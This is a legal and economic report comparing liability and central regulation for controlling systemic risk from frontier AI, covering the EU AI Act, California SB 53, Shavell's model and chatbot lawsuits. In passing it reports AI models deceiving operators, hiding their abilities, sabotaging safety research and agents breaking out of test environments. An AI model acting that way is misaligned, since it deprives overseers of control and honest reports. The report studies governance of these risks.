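# Liability and central regulation as ways of controlling systemic risk from frontier AI

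## Systemic risk and the two ways of controlling it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, and that other companies can build it into their products. Only a few companies develop such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Because one model is used in so many places, a fault or a dangerous ability in it could do far more harm than a defective car. The usual worries are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks that a model runs by itself, and models that escape their developers' control. These are examples of systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm that arises from a model's general capabilities and can spread through society.

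There are two competing legal strategies for limiting that risk. In a liability-based regime, companies choose their own precautions and pay damages if a court holds them responsible for harm. The United States comes closest to this. In a centralised regime, one public authority sets safety duties and enforces them before any harm occurs. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, under which the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Lawyers describe liability as ex post, because it applies after the harm, and regulation as ex ante, because it applies before. Economists analysed the choice between them decades ago for explosives, drugs and nuclear power, and much of the present argument over AI reuses their reasoning.

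### What counts as systemic risk

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has three conditions, all of which must hold. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health, safety or fundamental rights, public security, or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the companies that build on a model to the people who use their products. The definition does not specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

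The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the state of the art, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models on record. A model that meets this definition today may therefore no longer meet it in two years, even though it can still help a bomb-maker as much as before. The Act also sets a fixed threshold. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rule in Article 51 that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. More and more models cross this threshold as computing gets cheaper. The Commission can also designate a model by decision, on criteria that include its size, its autonomy and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Kierans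 and colleagues find it unclear what, apart from size and the number of business users, would lead the Commission to designate a model.

Systemic risk is easy to confuse with the Act's other large category, high risk, which depends on what people use a system for. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a system that evaluates job candidates, which is high-risk because employment is one of the sensitive areas the Act lists. The general model underneath it may carry systemic risk regardless of how people use it.

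American lawmakers have tended to write about "catastrophic risk" instead, and have defined it with numerical thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, the harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model did one of a few listed things. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarizes the list as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crime that the model commits autonomously, and loss of control. The help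 with weapons must be at expert level, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

The numbers changed during drafting, probably through bargaining. An earlier California Assembly analysis gives the threshold as more than 100 people. It also includes damage to "rights in money or property", while the later text refers to damage to property or loss of it. The later wording seems to make it less certain how far a purely financial loss counts.

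California also defines frontier models more narrowly than Europe does. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold is ten times Europe's. The EU would therefore presume that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but California would not classify it as a frontier model.

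Each definition has different gaps. California's law does not cover what Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls more immediate risks, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The single-incident condition also excludes harm that accumulates. If criminals used a model to steal $100 from each of 20 million people over a year, the $2 billion total would count only if the whole campaign were treated as one incident. California's list also omits harm to elections and to the general reliability of what people read, while the European phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to cover both.

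In exchange, the European definition is less precise, and a company cannot tell from it how bad an outcome has to be. It covers only risks specific to the most capable models, so a cheap, somewhat older model that does comparable damage in the hands of thousands of criminals may fall outside it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Kierans and colleagues argue that systemic risk can begin during training, when a model first acquires the ability to deceive or to get round safety measures, and that a developer may run its best systems internally for a long time before anyone outside sees them. If they are right, part of the danger arises before the European definition starts to apply. California's definition is broader on this point because it includes development and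 storage as well as use and deployment.

### The two regimes in pure form

In a pure liability regime, the developer, not a regulator, decides which tests to run and how much to spend on safeguards before releasing a model. Courts get involved only if somebody is hurt and sues, and they then decide whether the company must pay the victim and how much. A company that foresees such a lawsuit will take precautions to avoid it, so if the threat is credible, most of the safety benefit comes without a trial.

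In a pure centralised regime, the authority acts first. It writes the duties, demands documents and test results, and can restrict a model whose developer has not satisfied it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) calls the strictest version a licensing regime, in which a company needs permission before it develops or deploys certain systems. Regulators also impose fines after the fact, but these differ from damages because they punish the breach of a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. Damages depend on harm, and a company can owe them even if it broke no rule.

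Real systems use both methods. SB 53 requires large American developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks, so they already have some duties that apply before any harm occurs. The EU has product liability law alongside the AI Act, although it dropped a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. The two methods also interact in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that American judges treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness, and normally treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for escaping liability.

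### Tort, negligence, strict liability and product liability

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for monetary damages, even without a prior contract with the defendant. In the United States, judges make most tort law by deciding individual cases, and each state has its own version.

One hypothetical case in van der Merwe and colleagues shows how the main kinds of liability differ. Researchers at a company are testing a powerful model and ask it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm gets through a hole in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and causes serious property damage.

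Under negligence, the company is liable if it caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. The court would consider how the company contained the model, what better containment would have cost, and what other developers do. If it finds the precautions reasonable, the company pays nothing and the owners of the machines bear the loss. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts reserve strict liability for a few situations, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are slow to add new ones. Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. People often call it strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. It would apply to the worm only if a court regarded the model as a defective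 product.

Negligence also differs from strict liability because a company that meets the negligence standard has no financial reason to care about the harm that remains. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* uses the example of a manufacturer whose defect rate is low enough to count as non-negligent. That manufacturer ignores the injuries from the remaining defects when it decides how many units to make. A careful AI developer deciding whether to serve ten million users or a billion is in much the same position. Strict liability would make it pay for the extra harm that comes with the extra users.

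Courts normally award compensatory damages, which are meant to match the victim's loss. They can sometimes add a further sum, called punitive damages, to punish the defendant or deter others.

### Why a company left alone takes too little care

A developer pays for its own safety work, including testers, evaluations and sales lost when a release is delayed, but other people would bear most of the harm from a large accident. A company that weighs only its own costs and gains will therefore spend too little on safety, even if nobody there is reckless. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Damages correct it by making the company pay for the harm, while a rule requires the precaution directly.

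How much care is enough? American negligence law has a well-known answer in the form of an inequality, which bears the name of the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of the harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the amount by which the probability falls. The reasoning is older than the formula. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs at the time had none, so the owner had followed common practice. The court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo that was lost without one. The case means that an AI developer cannot defend itself simply by showing that its competitors were equally lax.

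If a precaution such as a longer round of testing before release costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion harm by half a percentage point, it reduces the expected harm by $25 million, two and a half times its cost. The precaution is therefore worthwhile for society, and a court applying the formula would find it negligent to omit it. A company certain that it would have to pay for the harm would also take the precaution, purely out of self-interest.

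Now suppose that only one such harm in three leads to a successful lawsuit, because in the other cases the victims never learn that the model was involved, cannot prove it, or give up. The precaution still prevents $25 million of expected harm, but the company expects it to save only a third of that in damages, about $8.3 million. That is less than the $10 million the precaution costs, so the company skips it, even if its managers have estimated the danger perfectly. In this example, the precaution saves the company money only if more than 40 percent of such harms lead to a successful lawsuit.

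The $8.3 million figure assumes that the precaution saves the company only the damages from accidents it prevents. This holds under strict liability, where the company pays for accidents whether or not it took the precaution. It also holds under negligence if courts require proof that the precaution would have prevented the accident. If courts do not require that proof, the company owes for every accident when it skips the precaution and for none when it takes it, so the incentive can be much stronger. With a starting risk of 1 percent, skipping the precaution would then expose the company to about $16.7 million in expected damages even if only one in three suits succeeded, so it would buy the tests after all.

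Either method could repair the incentive. A court could use punitive damages to triple the award in the cases that succeed, which would bring the expected saving back to $25 million. That works only if the company can pay $15 billion. A regulator could instead require the tests, but it would have to be right about how much they reduce the risk. If the true reduction is a tenth of a percentage point, the tests are worth $5 million, and the rule makes every company that follows it spend $5 million more than that.

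### Shavell's four conditions

The standard account of when to prefer liability and when to prefer regulation comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) lists four factors that determine the choice. Most of the examples below come from its mathematical companion, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983).

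The first consideration is who knows more about the risk. Liability lets the company or person who creates a risk decide what precautions to take, which is an advantage when they understand the risk better than an official could. Shavell asks how much an authority would know about the chance that a particular backyard tree will fall on a neighbour's garage. The advantage shrinks when the danger is common knowledge, as with driving fast past a school. Officials can have the advantage when judging the danger takes medical or ecological expertise that ordinary businesses lack.

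The second condition is whether the injurer could pay. Someone who cannot pay the damages a court might award is "judgment-proof", and the threat of a suit does not fully deter them. Shavell lists dam collapses, explosions and nuclear accidents among the events that can cause harm exceeding even a large firm's assets.

Another condition is the chance that the responsible party will escape suit, on which the one-in-three figure above depends. Shavell gives several reasons this might happen. The harm may be hard to trace, as when nobody can tell whether a lung cancer came from the workplace, medical X-rays or neither. It may appear only decades later. Or it may be spread across so many people that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

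The fourth condition, administrative cost, favours liability. A regulator has to check on everyone all the time, while courts have work to do only when something goes wrong. If proper care removed the danger completely, a liability system would cost nothing to run because no one would ever need to use it. Shavell (2012) later made this point formally for negligence, and concluded that courts can examine a defendant's behaviour in more detail than inspectors do because they examine so few defendants. In practice the saving may be smaller. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) says that American courts had turned themselves into "little regulatory agencies" in areas such as toxic substances and medical malpractice, and that they do this job badly.

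Shavell thought that society had, broadly, chosen sensibly between liability and regulation. It leaves everyday accidents mostly to tort law, because it is clear who injured whom and the damage is modest, and it regulates major hazards to health and the environment. He qualifies this in the companion paper, adding that interest groups shape the actual rules and that legislators rarely calculate costs and benefits explicitly.

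Frontier AI developers know their own models far better than any agency does, which favours liability, but the size of the possible harms and the difficulty of tracing many of them favour regulation. Administrative cost is perhaps the least important of the four conditions here, since an authority would have only a few companies to watch. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. They give tort law a supporting role, as a stopgap until rules exist and afterwards as a reason for companies to do more than the rules require.

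### Using both at once

The main result of Shavell's model is that a combination of liability and regulation usually does better than either method alone.

A party spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. Society wants to minimize the total of spending and expected harm, x + p(x)h. This total is lowest when one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which is Hand's inequality applied dollar by dollar.

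Under liability the party minimises something different:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability of a suit once harm has occurred, and y is the value of the party's assets. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and those assets, because nobody can pay more than they have. The party therefore behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is. With q at one third, the developer in the earlier example treats its $5 billion harm as if it were about $1.7 billion. It still takes more care when the danger is greater, at least until the harm reaches the limit of its assets, but it always takes too little.

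Regulation fails because the regulator in the model cannot see how dangerous each party is. It knows only how the dangers are spread across the group, so it sets a single standard to fit the average. Parties safer than average then have to spend too much, and more dangerous ones spend too little. Which method works better depends on the size of the two methods' errors. Regulation works better if q or y is low enough, or if the parties are similar enough that one standard suits nearly all of them. Otherwise, liability works better.

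When liability and regulation both apply, each party takes either the legal minimum level of care or the level that the threat of a suit would induce, whichever is higher. The threat of a suit leads the more dangerous parties to exceed the minimum, so the regulator can set it lower than it would without liability. This spares the safer parties some unnecessary expense.

Shavell illustrates this with parties whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally likely. A regulator working alone would do best to require $86.12 of care from everyone. The table gives the results for three combinations of assets and chance of being sued.

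| Assets | Chance of suit | Better method if only one applies | Best standard if both apply | Who the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Parties whose harm would be under about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Parties whose harm would be under about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | Everyone |

In the first two rows, combining liability and regulation works better than using either alone. In the last row, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make anyone do more than the legal minimum, so adding liability to regulation gains nothing. Combining the two therefore helps only if the liability system still has some force.

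Shavell also considers a case where the regulator knows something the parties do not. He splits the harm into a part that depends on each party's circumstances, which only that party knows, and a part common to all of them, which only the regulator knows. He assumes that the regulator cannot pass this information on because it is too complex or technical. In his example, the common part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and the parties, who cannot tell which, plan for the middle figure. If it is actually $20,000, the best standard to use alongside liability rises from $70 to $81. If it is zero, it is best to have no standard, because the parties are already more careful than they need to be. A government with classified knowledge of weapons programmes might be in the same position relative to AI developers, at least for some of the risks on California's list.

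In the model, the regulator is at a disadvantage because it must set one standard for many very different parties. This objection to regulation is weaker for frontier AI than for garages and trees, because frontier developers are few and build rather similar things, so an authority could look at each of them separately. Both liability and regulation are harder to apply to AI than in the model, where everyone knows p(x), the exact amount by which a given precaution lowers the chance of disaster. Engineers can estimate this for a dam or a milk-processing plant from long experience. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI model that might help to make a weapon, and neither a developer nor a regulator could at present defend the half a percentage point in the example above with much confidence.

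## How American liability law acts on frontier developers

American courts judge a particular injury after it has happened, so they do not have to estimate in advance how much a precaution lowers the chance of disaster. Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

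A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law allows damages for that kind of injury. The company usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that she would lose even if everything she alleges were true. If the judge denies the motion, the case moves to discovery, where each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Discovery is especially useful to a plaintiff suing an AI developer, because the test results and internal warnings that could prove carelessness are in the company's files.

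### Duty

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. This matters for systemic risk because most victims of a large cyberattack or an engineered disease would never have used the model that helped cause it.

The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem" and gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. The customer has no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer was careless. The same gap could exclude some very large losses. If a model shut down a payment network for a week without damaging any machines, thousands of shops would lose sales, but most of them probably could not recover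 the money from the developer in negligence.

Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend the duty so that developers must take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person performed them. This would cover fraud and, presumably, the attack on the payment network.

### Breach

A court decides whether a company was careless by asking what a reasonable developer would have done. Hand's inequality expresses the logic of this test, but juries seldom calculate anything. They consider expert testimony, statutes and what other companies do.

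Industry custom helps plaintiffs more than defendants. Courts treat a failure to follow common safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, but following them is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat owner liable for not providing a working radio, although tugboats did not customarily carry one. He accepted that custom is often a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

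The plaintiff's task is harder when nobody has invented a precaution that would have prevented the harm. If a model deceives its operators and no known training method would have stopped it from doing so, she may be unable to name a precaution the company should have taken, except perhaps not releasing the model.

Violating a safety statute can also establish breach, under a doctrine called negligence per se. Four of eight suits that users and families have brought against OpenAI use this doctrine, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers cite California's criminal statutes on aiding a suicide and on involuntary manslaughter.

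### Causation

The plaintiff must next show that the injury would not have happened if the company had taken proper care, and that it was a foreseeable result of the carelessness.

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how a developer contests liability. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "misuse" of the chatbot, as Thubron describes in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company argues that he broke terms of service that forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It also says his chat logs show that he dated his first suicidal thoughts to the age of 11, years before he used the product.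 The family's lawyer replies that Raine used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it, so a developer can still contest liability when its agent does something nobody predicted.

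### Crimes committed with a model

Many of the worst scenarios involve a criminal misusing a model. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. Under the modern approach, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly warned that criminals may misuse their models, which makes it harder for them to call such misuse unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible concept. Some courts have also protected gun manufacturers against claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society. States could therefore differ widely in how they treat AI developers.

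Courts are now considering this question in suits over two mass shootings. The first was at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs have since amended their complaints, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the new versions too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, November 25, 2026).

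The second shooting, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, gives the plaintiffs a better argument on foreseeability. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the complaints. OpenAI closed the account but did not alert the police, and the shooter opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers 30 further complaints, filed in September by people present at the shooting, which allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations influenced the decision and says the cases belong in a Canadian court.

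Plaintiffs can also plead negligent entrustment, the claim traditionally used against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. It is the first claim in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for a woman who alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her. The claim suits dangerous models fairly well, because the plaintiff has to show only that the developer gave the model to someone the developer should not have trusted, not that the model was defective.

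### Damages and court orders

A successful plaintiff receives compensation for losses she can prove, and occasionally punitive damages. After a death, the family can claim for its own loss, and the estate can bring the claims the dead person would have had. Proving that a loss occurred is rarely the main difficulty in these cases, because the injuries are clear.

Courts can also act before an injury. In the harassment case, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order resembles a regulator's, but the judge could issue it only because an identifiable person believed she was in danger and went to court.

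### Product liability and abnormally dangerous activities

Plaintiffs usually add a product liability claim, hoping to avoid proving carelessness. A product can be defective because of its design or because its maker failed to warn adequately. Courts may judge a design by what consumers can legitimately expect or by whether its risks outweigh its benefits. But a court must first decide that a model is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts most often did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. Two years later, Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly settled the question.

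Even if models count as products, product liability law generally applies only after a company sells or distributes something commercially. It therefore doesn't cover harm from internal testing, stolen models, or many open releases, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and run. It also focuses on the finished product and its consumers, so a developer that tested recklessly but eventually sold a safe model would not be liable under it.

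The other route is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the common law in works called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its second Restatement of Torts lists six factors:

- a high degree of risk of some harm
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care
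- how far the activity is from common usage
- whether it is inappropriate to the place
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Frontier development meets some of the criteria for strict liability better than others. Only a few companies do it, and the harm could be enormous, but its value to the community is also large. Another criterion is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. A developer that wants to avoid strict liability will say that it can, but plaintiffs can then ask why the developer did not take that care.

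Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably add frontier development to the list. But they note that courts usually refuse to apply this kind of liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. That would probably exclude openly released models. The case is less clear for a model that customers use on the company's own servers. The table compares how each doctrine would treat the main ways a model could cause physical harm.

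| How the harm happens | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing or use | Applies | Does not apply | Possible, if courts extend the list |
| Theft of a badly secured model | Applies | Does not apply | Uncertain |
| Open release | Applies | Often does not apply | Unlikely |
| A commercial chatbot injures its user | Applies | Applies if the model is a product | Uncertain |
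| A customer commits a crime with the model | Applies if the crime was foreseeable, but states differ | Applies if the model is a product and weak safeguards count as a defect | Uncertain |

### Negligence or strict liability

Many legal scholars consider negligence the wrong basis for AI liability. Among those Ramakrishnan responds to, Renee Henson (2024) defends strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, Gabriel Weil would combine strict liability with punitive damages, and Matthew Scherer (2016) would ordinarily apply it to systems that a specialised agency has not certified as safe. Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which may be impossible if nobody knows how to make the model safe. The developer, which understands its engineering best, would have to decide how much care was worthwhile and whether to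 release the model at all, and a jury would not have to judge whether that engineering was reasonable.

Ramakrishnan's main reply concerns benefits that go to people other than the developer. Suppose that releasing a model that finds software flaws is worth $10 billion to the public, mostly because defenders use it to repair their systems, while criminals use it to do $2 billion of damage. Society is $8 billion better off. But if the developer earns only $1 billion and must pay for all the damage, it loses $1 billion, so it withholds the model. Under negligence, a court could find the release reasonable, and the developer would go ahead.

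This argument is good for models that help far more people than they hurt. But the victims in the example still bear $2 billion in uncompensated losses, and the result depends on estimates that are easy to inflate. If the public benefit were only $1.5 billion, the release would do net harm, but a jury that believed the developer's higher figure would still approve it. The argument is also much weaker for detailed help with biological weapons, because few legitimate users need it.

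He also tries to address the complaint about proof with what he calls a malfunction doctrine, modelled on one in product liability. If a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or that clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could infer negligence from the behaviour, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the company would have to prove that it had been careful.

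Ramakrishnan's examples are a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. He expects plaintiffs in such cases to find enough evidence of negligence in discovery even without the rule. The rule would still make their suits cheaper and more certain, which would raise the settlements they could obtain. It would help plaintiffs less when the model's answers look harmless on their own, which is in effect what OpenAI says about the information the Florida gunman received.

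Ramakrishnan defends negligence but does not think any version of tort law can govern frontier AI alone. He ends by calling for regulation that applies before harm occurs.

### Where the leading cases stand

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech, that it provided a service, not a product, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty (George Mason University slides, 2026).

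In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the product liability claims. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that stage, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate" why a language model's words are speech (quoted in Futurism). She also kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI. That part of the ruling is relevant to frontier developers that supply models to other businesses.

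The ruling was a more limited victory than headlines suggested. On a motion to dismiss, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Other courts do not have to follow a federal trial judge's ruling, and no appeal court will review her reasoning because the defendants agreed to settle the case and four others in January 2026. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that the terms were not immediately available. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

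In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 California suits against OpenAI, including *Raine* (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the petition, and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The judge froze all 12 cases until another judge took charge of them, which halted new discovery motions and challenges to the complaints. The San Francisco court now handles the pretrial work, including the shared question of whether GPT-4o was a defective product, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*.

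Federal courts are hearing some related claims separately. One of the 12 suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT. His own estate sued in federal court, and OpenAI asked the judge to defer to the state case. The judge refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

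Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report 13 more suits in two days in October, including four that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the San Francisco proceeding. State attorneys general brought eight of the 13, mainly alleging that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. These eight suits mix liability and central regulation, since a public official enforces the law but must still persuade a court.

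On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Coverage of the litigation up to then reports filings, procedural rulings and settlements, but no jury verdict against a frontier developer and no appellate decision on whether a chatbot is a product.

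### Delay and settlement

Van der Merwe and colleagues estimate that a final judgment often comes several years, and sometimes decades, after a claim. The litigation over social media and children is probably the closest comparison. A federal court consolidated those cases in 2022 and expected to hold the first test trial only in the summer of 2026, according to Crowell's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*. A similar wait would put the first trial in the coordinated ChatGPT cases around 2030, though this is a rough guess. Individual cases can move faster, but OpenAI has already replaced GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, several times.

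Settlements further slow the development of the law. Most viable tort claims end in a settlement, which compensates the plaintiff but sets no precedent on what reasonable care requires of developers. A company that faces many similar suits can also settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so the resulting appellate rulings may favour developers more than a typical case would.

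But companies sometimes change their products before a court rules. Character.AI announced in late 2025 that it would stop open-ended conversations between its chatbots and users under 18, about a year after Garcia sued. OpenAI restricted discussions of suicide with minors after the Raine suit, although Thubron reports that it relaxed some other mental health restrictions a month later. Both companies were also under pressure from the press, so the lawsuits may only partly explain the new restrictions.

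### What individual injuries can settle about systemic risk

If courts hearing the suits over suicides decide that models are products, or that their output is not protected speech, victims of a later catastrophe could rely on those decisions. But the deaths in these suits are unusually easy to connect to a model, since each case has one victim and a written record of what the chatbot told them. The victims also used the product themselves.

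The shooting cases more closely resemble systemic risk because the victims had no relationship with OpenAI and a third party chose to commit the crime. If courts hold that a developer must act when its systems flag a customer who seems to be planning violence, the same reasoning could apply to a customer who seems to be planning a biological attack. A ruling that the shooter's choice ends the developer's responsibility would weaken the threat of liability for most deliberate misuse, including misuse that could kill thousands.

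None of the shooting or suicide cases involves liability for a model that escapes from a laboratory or damages critical infrastructure without anyone intending it. A developer deciding how carefully to contain its next model can therefore look to general principles and a tugboat case, but not to a judgment about a comparable accident.

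## Company safety frameworks and the laws behind them

With few court decisions to go by, developers have mostly written their own rules on testing and containment, which they publish in safety frameworks. In a framework, a company names the abilities that could make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests new models against these thresholds and promises certain safeguards for any model that crosses one. If this works as intended, the company commits to the safeguards before it has a finished model that it wants to sell.

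Company safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Three American states have since passed laws that make them compulsory for the largest developers, but the companies still choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

### From a threshold to a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "high" cybersecurity category for models capable enough at coding to help cause significant harm, especially if someone automates them or uses them at scale. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which chief executive Sam Altman said was the first to reach that category.

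*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed over what the category required. The framework calls for special safeguards at this level to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not shown such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

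OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify this in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI says it has no definitive test for this ability and relies on proxies.

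Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. A regulator would also have lacked a definitive test, but it would have had no product to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after its agents broke out of their test environments.

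### How a voluntary promise gains legal force

Kierans and colleagues argue from the tugboat case's standard of reasonable care that plaintiffs can use voluntary standards in court even if no statute requires them. Their main example is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. A 2024 supplement to the framework suggests that developers plan how to halt work on a system that poses unacceptable risk. In 2023, leading companies promised the White House that they would develop and adopt shared standards, with NIST's framework named as an example. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a plan to halt is now part of the accepted standard of practice, and that a company is liable for any damage that results from not having one.

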